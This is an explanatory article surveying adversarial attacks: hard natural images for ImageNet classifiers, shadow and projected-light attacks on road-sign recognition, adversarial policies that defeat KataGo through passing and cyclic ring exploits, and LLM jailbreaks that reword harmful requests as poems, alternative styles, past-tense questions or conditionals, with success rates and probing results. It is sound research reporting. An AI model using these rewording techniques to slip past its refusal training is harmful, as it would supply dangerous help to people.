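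The dataset covers 200 classes for which mistakes would be egregious, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle. It leaves out nearly identical classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. For dragonflies, the search started with 81,413 photographs, and the classifiers failed on 8,925 of them. Removing repeated confusions left 1,452, from which the students picked 80.

Many of the mistakes came from the surroundings. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Other mistakes were harder to explain. In a series of pictures of one swimming alligator, the label changed from cliff to lynx to fox squirrel.

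The photographs in ImageNet-A are genuine, but they are not typical as a collection. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, ImageNet's validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. A picture that looks ordinary to people can therefore be statistically unusual for a classifier.

The defenses of 2019 and 2020 did little to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the images correctly, and a version with adversarial training classified 1.68%. Training on ten times as many labelled pictures raised the score to 11.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the rest. Better network designs helped more, and the best model in the study reached 28.2%.

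Later models did far better on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 89.0% for a model trained on billions of pictures with accompanying text, but not on ImageNet's labels. That is close to the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. A smaller version working at a lower resolution scored 62.4%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a model trained on pictures without labels scored slightly below the Perception Encoder models. ImageNet-A is therefore largely solved as a test of ordinary accuracy.

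Selecting pictures that classifiers get wrong also selects mislabelled pictures, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect using 50,000 ImageNet pictures that people had relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of the whole set, but for 61% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Another 26% of those pictures had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the kind researchers hope to find, correctly labelled pictures of one object for which no classifier named anything that was there.

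ImageNet-A seems to have avoided most of this, probably thanks to the graduate students. Guo had one person check 200 of its pictures without seeing the models' answers. Of the 140 this person could decide, 10% were mislabeled, which is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. The other 60 were unclear, so the true share of all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. If a model scores 89%, its remaining errors may therefore include many correct answers that the dataset marks as wrong.

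### Shadows and projected light

A person can also change how a real object looks to a camera without touching it. Road signs are the usual test case. In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for a place on the sign where a simple-shaped shadow would make a classifier misread it. They used only the classifier's outputs, without access to its inner workings. With simulated shadows, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of test images from an American sign dataset and 90.5% from a German one. In trials with real shadows and a moving camera, it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

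In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected a computed pattern of light onto a stop sign. The attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and off for the next. The attack succeeded up to 99% of the time in dim surroundings, but bright daylight weakens the projection. Training the classifier on such projections reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 80%.

Shadows fall on road signs every sunny day, so a shadow looks more ordinary than a projected pattern, which a driver who looked closely would notice. Both attacks require someone to set up equipment near the road, and a person standing there could just knock the sign over, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out about stickers. Both studies tested how cameras and recognition software read a sign, not how a complete car with maps and other sensors would respond.

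### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that would allow all of these methods. The classifier only had to tell birds from bicycles. They chose this task because people do it reliably and existing classifiers were already perfect on normal pictures, so any failure would come from the attacker's choice of picture.

For each picture, a defender's program could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Write $o(x)$ for the label on which all the human judges agree. The program $f$ had to satisfy

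$$f(x) \in \{o(x), \text{abstain}\} \quad \text{for every such picture } x.$$

"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" proposed a contest in which a classifier had to avoid confident mistakes on every clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, however the attacker obtained it. A norm-based certificate covers only pictures close to known ones, and nobody knows how to prove that a classifier meets the broader condition. The contest would therefore have relied on attackers, who would have had each defense's full code. The first defense to survive for 90 days would have won half the prize money, and smaller prizes would have gone to those who broke a defense.

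The rules allowed abstaining because Brown and colleagues wanted programs that never make a confident mistake, a more modest aim than always being right. They gave the example of a home assistant that interprets speech as an instruction to text someone a private message. It can ask when its confidence in the name is low, but if it is confident and wrong, it sends the message to the wrong person. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures.

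Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* describes a contest in which a program lost if it made a single confident mistake. For example, a program was broken if it confidently called any submitted picture a bird when the judges unanimously saw a bicycle. An average error rate means little against an attacker, who can find one picture that works and send it repeatedly.

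Outside the contest, the rule doesn't account for attackers who want to shut a system down rather than mislead it, and who can do so by making it abstain. If a camera at a locked gate abstains, an employee stays locked out just as she would if it mistook her for somebody else.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that moved and rotated the picture. Each program could leave out the 20% of pictures on which it was least confident. An ordinary ResNet correctly classified 99.2% of pictures with common corruptions and 92.2% of the moved and rotated pictures, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of pictures changed by the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defense that scored 100% on every test.

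The contest seems to have stalled. Brown and colleagues wrote on their project page that they were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full version. The page still lists the launch as in preparation, though the project's code last changed in September 2020. The condition the contest was meant to test therefore still has no public winner.

### Fixed collections and fresh searches

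Defenders eventually did well on both the warm-up and ImageNet-A. They could prepare for the warm-up because it used three known attack methods. ImageNet-A is a fixed collection of pictures, and such a collection reflects the weaknesses of the models its makers had. Better models can learn to handle all of it, and the attacker can't respond with new pictures.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) tested adversarial training against two attacks that generate pictures. The defense worked quickly against the attack by Song and colleagues, because their generator stays the same after its initial training and the classifier can learn to handle the kinds of pictures it produces. It failed against the paper's own attack, whose generator keeps learning from the classifier and can move on to new kinds of pictures whenever the classifier improves. The paper describes its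 80% success rate as roughly comparable to the older attack's 88.8%, so the rates alone would not have shown that only the new attack would keep working after adversarial training.

An attacker can also find photographs that fool an accurate classifier. If a new classifier were wrong on only 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues started with, running their filter again with this classifier would still return about 800 pictures. Some would have wrong labels, as Guo's results suggest, but an attacker needs only one usable picture and can look through all 800 in an afternoon.

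Guo's data allow a rough check on real models. Guo first kept the ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. Guo then narrowed these to the 444 that showed only the labelled class according to two independent relabellings. On these clear, unaltered photographs, 36 other models, including some trained on billions of pictures, were right 44% of the time on average, up from 22% before the labels were cleaned up.

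## Legal moves that defeat superhuman Go programs

A Go player can only place a stone on an empty point or pass, so an attacker can use only legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games, although amateurs could beat the attacking program. Researchers call its way of playing an adversarial policy, meaning one trained to make a particular opponent fail rather than to play well in general.

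Wang and colleagues also describe a perturbation attack on Go, in which researchers added two moves to a position and KataGo then played badly when it searched very little. An adversarial policy has to win by playing its own moves, but one of the moves added in this attack was KataGo's, and an attacker who can choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

### Groups, eyes and loops

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins.

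An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning it is safe from capture, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, and players often leave it on the board because capturing it would take moves they can use elsewhere.

Occasionally a group closes into a ring with enemy stones inside. If the opponent then surrounds the ring from outside, the two sides may have to race to capture each other. Suppose the stones inside have three liberties and the ring has eight. The ring's owner needs three moves to capture the stones inside, so the owner can ignore five of the opponent's attacking moves. If the owner ignores a sixth, the opponent captures the ring first. People who know the rules can work this out by counting.

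### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The search tries out sequences of moves, adding one position at a time to the tree and running the network on it. Each addition is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches. With a single visit, KataGo chooses its move using only the network's output.

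To decide which sequence to extend, the search repeatedly picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + a\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}.$$

$V(c)$ is the average estimate for the positions already examined after move $c$, and $P(c)$ is the network's probability for $c$. The search has made $N$ visits to all the available moves, and $n(c)$ of them were to $c$. The constant $a$ sets how much the search explores. With $a = 1$ and $N = 100$, a move with $V = 0.6$, $P = 0.5$ and 80 visits scores 0.66. A move with $V = 0.5$, $P = 0.2$ and 9 visits scores 0.70, so the search examines it next.

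The search can therefore correct some of the network's mistakes, but $V$ and $P$ both depend on the network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe and the saving move as pointless, the search will rarely visit the sequences that would reveal these mistakes.

KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its network learned to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest 2022 version played better than any human with more than 128 search visits per move.

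### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. They used training data only from the adversary's own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's network started out random and would have lost every game against the full program, so they began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. By the end, its opponent was using 131,072 search visits per move.

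The adversary also chooses its moves by searching. An ordinary search would assume that KataGo replies as the adversary would, so whenever it is KataGo's turn in an imagined sequence, the adversary runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a reply from its probabilities. This requires a copy of KataGo, which anyone can download, but the attacker doesn't have to look inside it. The predicted replies underestimate KataGo's strength because they come from the network without search. Simulating KataGo's full search would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits in that search.

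### The passing exploit

The first attack this method produced made KataGo end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secured one corner and left a few hopeless stones scattered over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, and then the adversary did too. Under the rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

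This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, using 0.13% of the computation that went into training KataGo. Searching with as few as 32 visits was enough for KataGo to withstand the attack.

Some people objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality, because human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. That is a fair point about Go skill, but Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these computer rules, among others, and that they had set it to use them, with its options for human-style play switched off. KataGo's score estimates were also badly wrong under these rules. In a sample of 250 games, it predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

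The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version. The researchers repeated the whole training process against it, which produced a very different attack.

### The cyclic attack

In the new attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures it. An expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary set up a small group that looked dead. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded it, forming a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly closed in on the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the game because the adversary captured the ring.

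In most such games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% almost throughout and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games. Its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's by the original estimate, and 10% by a later one.

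The table shows that more search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also studied ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. The ring's capture came about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used ten million visits. A search that considered ten possibilities at every turn would have to check a hundred times as many sequences to look two moves further ahead. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still picked a losing move when the researchers gave it a billion visits.

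The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Its wins over KataGo therefore can't be explained by greater overall skill at Go. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it as both Black and White. The team also let the public play it on an online server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a beginner.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never win against such programs.

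People did much better once they understood the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 out of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. A memorised sequence of moves would not work against so many different opponents, so the attack must be a general strategy.

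### Legal moves, strange games

Every move in these attacks is legal, but the games are statistically unusual. The expert's analysis describes the adversary's moves as non-standard and weak from the beginning. A later attacker opened by passing several times in a row, which gave the opponent free moves.

A human expert would notice this at once, but wouldn't necessarily take it as a warning. Beginners make strange, weak moves too, and the adversary plays at about their level, so someone watching the first 50 moves would probably conclude that KataGo was beating a beginner. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large lead by then, so its early confidence was reasonable. Its serious misjudgment came later, when the ring was in danger.

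### Why KataGo misjudges rings

The best-established part of the explanation is that the ring itself causes the misjudgment. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one position and had a gap in the other. The difference barely affected the score and did not change the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

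The researchers also compared activity inside the network for such pairs. Most of the difference at one late layer was in a few of its 256 channels, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. They think the error may start earlier in the network and be clearest at that layer.

The cause of the error is less certain. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network evaluates a group with a local rule that passes information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started and the network would count the same liberties again, so it might count four liberties as eight or twelve. This would explain why KataGo rates rings as so safe, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody on the team found such a rule in the network.

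Self-play may explain why training didn't correct the error. Rings are rare in normal games, and when KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge them in the same way, so neither tries to trap the other's ring. A faulty rule could therefore give the right answer for nearly every group that came up in training.

Go programs have had other elementary blind spots. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a chasing pattern that beginners learn. KataGo has separate, hand-written code that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. Developers can write such a fix only for a flaw they know about, and Wang and colleagues did not know about the problem with rings until their adversary exploited it.

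### Three attempts at a defense

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defenses. They first had to define a successful defense, because Go has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. Their main requirement was that the program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. They also wanted successful attacks to require a lot of computation.

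The table gives the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier training it built on, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program. This share matters because anyone with as much compute as KataGo's developers used can, in principle, train an equally good program, which would win half its games against KataGo. A high win rate is more worrying when the attacker used far less. The attackers always used 600 visits per move. Most of the figures come from a longer version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

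| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 (hand-made positions) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (hand-made positions) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Same | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (hand-made positions) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
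| Same | New cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final-round cyclic | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Same | Final-round cyclic | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Same | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Same | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions with rings. Wu spent hours choosing examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. This adversarial training worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo used search.

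The attackers then retrained, and their new versions won again. Against the December 2023 version, one of them found the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and has to capture one back to make up for it. A rule against recreating earlier positions forbids that capture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched more.

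In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%, at the same numbers of visits as before. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 56% of its games even at 65,536 visits. Its training used 9% as much compute as KataGo's, but most of that went into the older attacker it started from. The retraining used less than 1%.

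Tseng and colleagues next ran nine automated rounds of training. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself to maintain its general skill.

The defender soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against, and could still beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers played badly by normal standards. The final attacker, which the defender had never trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

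To check the result, the researchers trained another attacker without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stalled. The original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program at 4,096 visits, so the defense helped. Longer training might still overcome it, since progress in such training can be sudden.

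The defense also weakened the program somewhat. When both versions used 4,096 visits, the defended one was still superhuman but lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 version. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so more rounds would require a lot of compute.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes each point on the board mainly from nearby points and spreads information outward over many layers. If this design caused the problem with rings, a different one might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which each part of the board can draw directly on every other part. They estimate that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

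The transformer was also vulnerable to rings. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attack used 467% as much compute as the transformer's training. This figure is higher than the others because the transformer had far less training than KataGo and the attacker's total includes all the training of the original adversary. The retraining alone took about 73% of the transformer's compute. The attack shows that the weakness can occur without a convolutional network, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues also mention a program that combines both designs, which other researchers found more robust than a similar convolutional program but still vulnerable.

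The transformer result is evidence against the part of Wu's account that attributes the weakness to convolutional networks, although a transformer could learn a similar faulty rule. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. In their training runs, the programs became more vulnerable as they became stronger. This fits the self-play explanation but doesn't prove it, because the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally.

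*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that the gift attacker and two of the cyclic attackers won between 55% and 91% of their games with just 64 visits against opponents with 512. This check addresses the possibility that some attackers won these tests only because they searched more, with 600 visits against 512.

Cyclic attacks all look much alike to human players, and someone who can defend against one can probably defend against the others. Training on an attack reliably stopped that attack, but it didn't teach the programs to handle rings in general, and programs trained on many versions still lost to new ones.

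### KataGo against the world's best player

Ordinary matches do not reliably reveal this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a card game, where programs that were closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. This result comes from only one training run per defense.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin started each game with two extra stones, a handicap that *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, values at about 17 points. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game.

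The accounts of the match describe strong conventional play and mention no captured ring. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by 4.5 points. In the third, according to 观察者网's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin avoided fights, held on to territory and won by 11.5 points.

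Shin's win was impressive because KataGo had dominated earlier games in which it gave professionals two stones. But the match tested how well KataGo plays against a strong opponent, not how well it resists the cyclic attack. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by conventional means, while Pelrine used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it nine. Pelrine's result shouldn't be expected against the 2026 program, which has had years of training on rings. The win rates in the table don't establish how vulnerable that program is, because they come from versions no newer than May 2024.

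## Harmful requests written as poems or in other grammatical forms

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests by giving them examples of requests and good responses. The examples can't cover every wording, so a model has to apply what it learned to new ones. KataGo failed to apply what it had learned to rings, which rarely came up in its training games. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a plain command may answer the same request when it is written in verse, in the past tense or as a hypothetical.

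These jailbreaks are ordinary in different senses. A question in the past tense is statistically typical of what people write to chatbots, though its meaning is openly harmful. A poem is also fluent, but few users send one. Its imagery may make it seem harmless to someone who skims it, but a careful reader would usually recognize the harmful request.

### Poems against prose

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine companies with 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand in English and Italian. Each poem set a short scene and ended with one instruction. The topics were weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems that escape human control. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and GPT-5 nano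 gave none.

Twenty poems are a small sample, and the study gives no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose. A larger test compared prose and verse using 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The language model DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a poem, with five of the handwritten poems as style examples. Every tested model received both versions of each request once, for a total of about 60,000 answers. The attack success rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse.

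| Company | Handwritten poems | Benchmark requests in prose | Benchmark requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 88% | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 80% | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Mistral AI | 87% | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Moonshot AI | 75% | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 70% | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 40% | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

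The increase in unsafe answers from prose to verse ranged from about 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 62 for DeepSeek's, so "Universal" in the paper's title is too strong. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models look much less safe in the first column. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the handwritten poems contained different requests from the automatic rewrites, but a skilled writer may well succeed where an automatic rewrite fails.

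Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models refuse poems more often, perhaps because they can't work out what the metaphors mean. The three GPT-5 models fit this pattern, with attack success rates on the benchmark poems of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1% from smallest to largest. Meta's two Llama 4 models don't fit it, and neither do Qwen's models, since the smaller one gave unsafe answers to 69% of these poems and the larger one to 55%.

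Verse raised the success rate in all 12 categories. The largest rise was for privacy violations, from 8% to 53%, and the smallest was for sexual content, from 12% to 37%.

### Judges and rewriting

Three language models labelled every answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. Five people checked a sample of 600 answers, giving 2,100 labels. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the people's labels and the models'. The three labelling models were also among the 25 models under test, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse.

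An answer could count as unsafe if it merely went along with a harmful request, so a successful attack didn't always produce usable instructions. Bisconti and colleagues think their success rates are probably a lower bound. But they cite evidence that automated judges label too many answers unsafe, which would make the rates too high. The judges used the same rules for prose and verse, so a general bias like this is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between the two.

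The rewriting is a bigger concern. The study used one model and one set of instructions to produce the verse, and another method might give different results. Instructions published in a later paper from the same group, Icaro Lab, show that the rewriting step changed more than the form of the requests, so some of the gap may come from those other changes.

The later paper, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), also contains a small comparison that supports this concern. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 20 harmful requests, each written as both a poem and prose. The model gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. On the benchmark requests, it gave unsafe answers to 47% of the verse and 10% of the prose. Twenty pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason to doubt that poetic form explains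 the whole gap.

The study tested models with their providers' default safety settings and used a single message for each attack. It didn't test protections that a company can add around a model, such as a classifier that checks answers before users see them. Outside researchers would also find it hard to repeat this line of work exactly, because in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a companion study that uses folktales, Icaro Lab withholds its prompts and the models' answers and considers requests for access case by case.

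### Other styles and newer models

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) covers newer models but doesn't include poetry. It uses harmful MLCommons requests rewritten in five styles, including bureaucratic language and theological debate, each with an extra task such as interpreting a text. The 31 models tested gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. For the rewritten requests, the rates ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 30.2%.

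These rates are higher than those for poems, probably because the requests and the scoring were different. All five models that appear in both studies did worse in the later one, so the higher rates aren't evidence that newer models are less safe. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B was 8.9% with benchmark poems and 55.6% with the five styles. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 0.6% and 25.5%. The extra tasks may have distracted the models from the harm, and the judges had instructions to label an answer unsafe when in doubt. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so neither set of rates describes the newest systems.

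The tone of a harmful request can also affect whether a model answers it. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tested eleven tones on several families of models and found that fearful, curious and compassionate wording was especially effective at getting harmful answers, and that larger models were not reliably safer.

### What matters in a poem

Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a poem cause the failure. In 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they changed one poetic device at a time, such as rhyme, metre or alliteration. They removed the device from poems that had worked and added it to prose that Qwen3-14B had refused.

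No single device was decisive. On average, changing one device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into refusals, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. In those seven cases, the model stopped refusing because the researchers had replaced explicit words with milder ones to make the lines rhyme, not because of the rhyme itself.

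They then tested vocabulary directly by moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This changed the outcomes, while swapping more neutral words had no such effect. The result suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse certain words, a shortcut much like the cardboard box in the cherry example. This may also explain why verse raised the success rate least for sexual content, where the harmful words are hard to avoid.

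Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes when the model generates a new one. They summarised the weights for each request as 72 averages, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of token, such as figurative words and punctuation. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal activity.

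One probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others, used to predict whether the answer would be unsafe, were only 67% accurate for prose and 66% for verse, where guessing would be right about half the time. The model's internal activity therefore differs clearly between verse and prose, but this difference is little help in predicting which poems the model will refuse.

Length may partly explain the 98.5%, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight per token falls as the text grows, from 1/100 with 100 tokens to 1/330 with 330. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged the weights to control for length, but averaging doesn't remove this difference, which a probe could use. Length might also help the poems get past refusal. A comparison with equally long prose would test both possibilities.

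The results come from one model with its reasoning mode switched off. The experiments with poetic devices also used only 30 pairs, so small differences between devices could be due to chance.

### Past tense and other forms of grammar

A short harmful request in plain prose can get past refusal training when it is reworded as a question about the past. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested this with 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. With up to 20 different past-tense rewordings per request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 88% of the requests, or 65% under a stricter automated judge.

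Counting any success among several tries makes an attack look stronger. If each try works with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A request that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Counting any success in 20 tries is reasonable for an attacker who can keep asking, but it is a poor guide to how often a typical single request works. Even on the first attempt, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of the past-tense requests.

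Questions about the future worked less well, with a 61% success rate on GPT-4o after 20 tries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 53% for questions about the past and 5% for those about the future. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that training may have included more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. OpenAI's early reasoning models were also vulnerable, with a 78% success rate on o1-preview, although their answers were often less specific and so less useful to an attacker.

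The attack changed two things at once, because it turned present-tense commands into past-tense questions. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two. They started with 100 harmful commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms:

- a statement
- a hypothetical, or conditional, sentence
- a version that replaces the main verb with a noun
- active questions in the present, past and future tense
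- a question in the passive voice

The researchers tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They tried every request ten times in each form, including the original command, on each model, and counted a success if at least one answer was harmful. The conditional form worked best on every model. Its success rate exceeded that of commands by 15 percentage points on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and by 71 on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. Turning a command into a question raised the success rate, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further.

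A guard model scored the answers. Klerings and colleagues checked 120 of its labels by hand and disagreed with ten. In nine of those, the guard model had labeled a harmful or compliant answer as a refusal, so the published rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

Repeated tries account for part of these increases. For the smallest version of Gemma 2, the worst-case increase was 60 points with ten tries, but 24 points when the model answered once and always chose its most likely next token.

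Larger models weren't consistently safer. In three of the eight model families, the larger version had the bigger rise.

### Signs of harm and a feature for commands

A model might answer a harmful hypothetical because it fails to register the harm, or because it registers the harm but doesn't refuse. Klerings and colleagues used a probe to distinguish these explanations. At each layer, a model represents a request as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful commands to get $u$, and over harmless commands on similar topics to get $v$. They then scored each new request by

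$$s(h) = \cos(h,u) - \cos(h,v),$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. After averaging the scores over all layers, they labelled a request harmful if the result was zero or more.

The probe was right about 70% of the time, both for commands it hadn't seen and for the other grammatical forms. It made errors partly because the harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones. Its accuracy hardly changed with grammar, while the models' refusals changed a great deal. Harm was about as easy to detect from the model's internal activity when the model answered as when it refused.

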